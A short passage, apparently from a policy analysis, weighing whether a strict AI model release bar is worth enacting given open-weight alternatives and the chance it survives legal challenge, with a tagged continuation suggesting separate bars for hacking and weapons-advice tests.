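The open-weight gap, however, weakens the case for the strong law, because a release bar prevents less harm if attackers can soon download a similar model. If the strong law prevents 30 units instead of 50, *p* would have to be above 60% in the first row, and above 46% in the third, for the strong law to be the better choice.

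A legislature can also use a different value of *p* for each part of the release bar. It might give a bar based on a hacking test a 60% chance of surviving and one based on a weapons-advice test a 20% chance. As a rough guide, the hacking bar clears every threshold in the table and the advice bar clears none. The legislature could enact the hacking bar now and wait for a ruling on model outputs before adding the advice bar.
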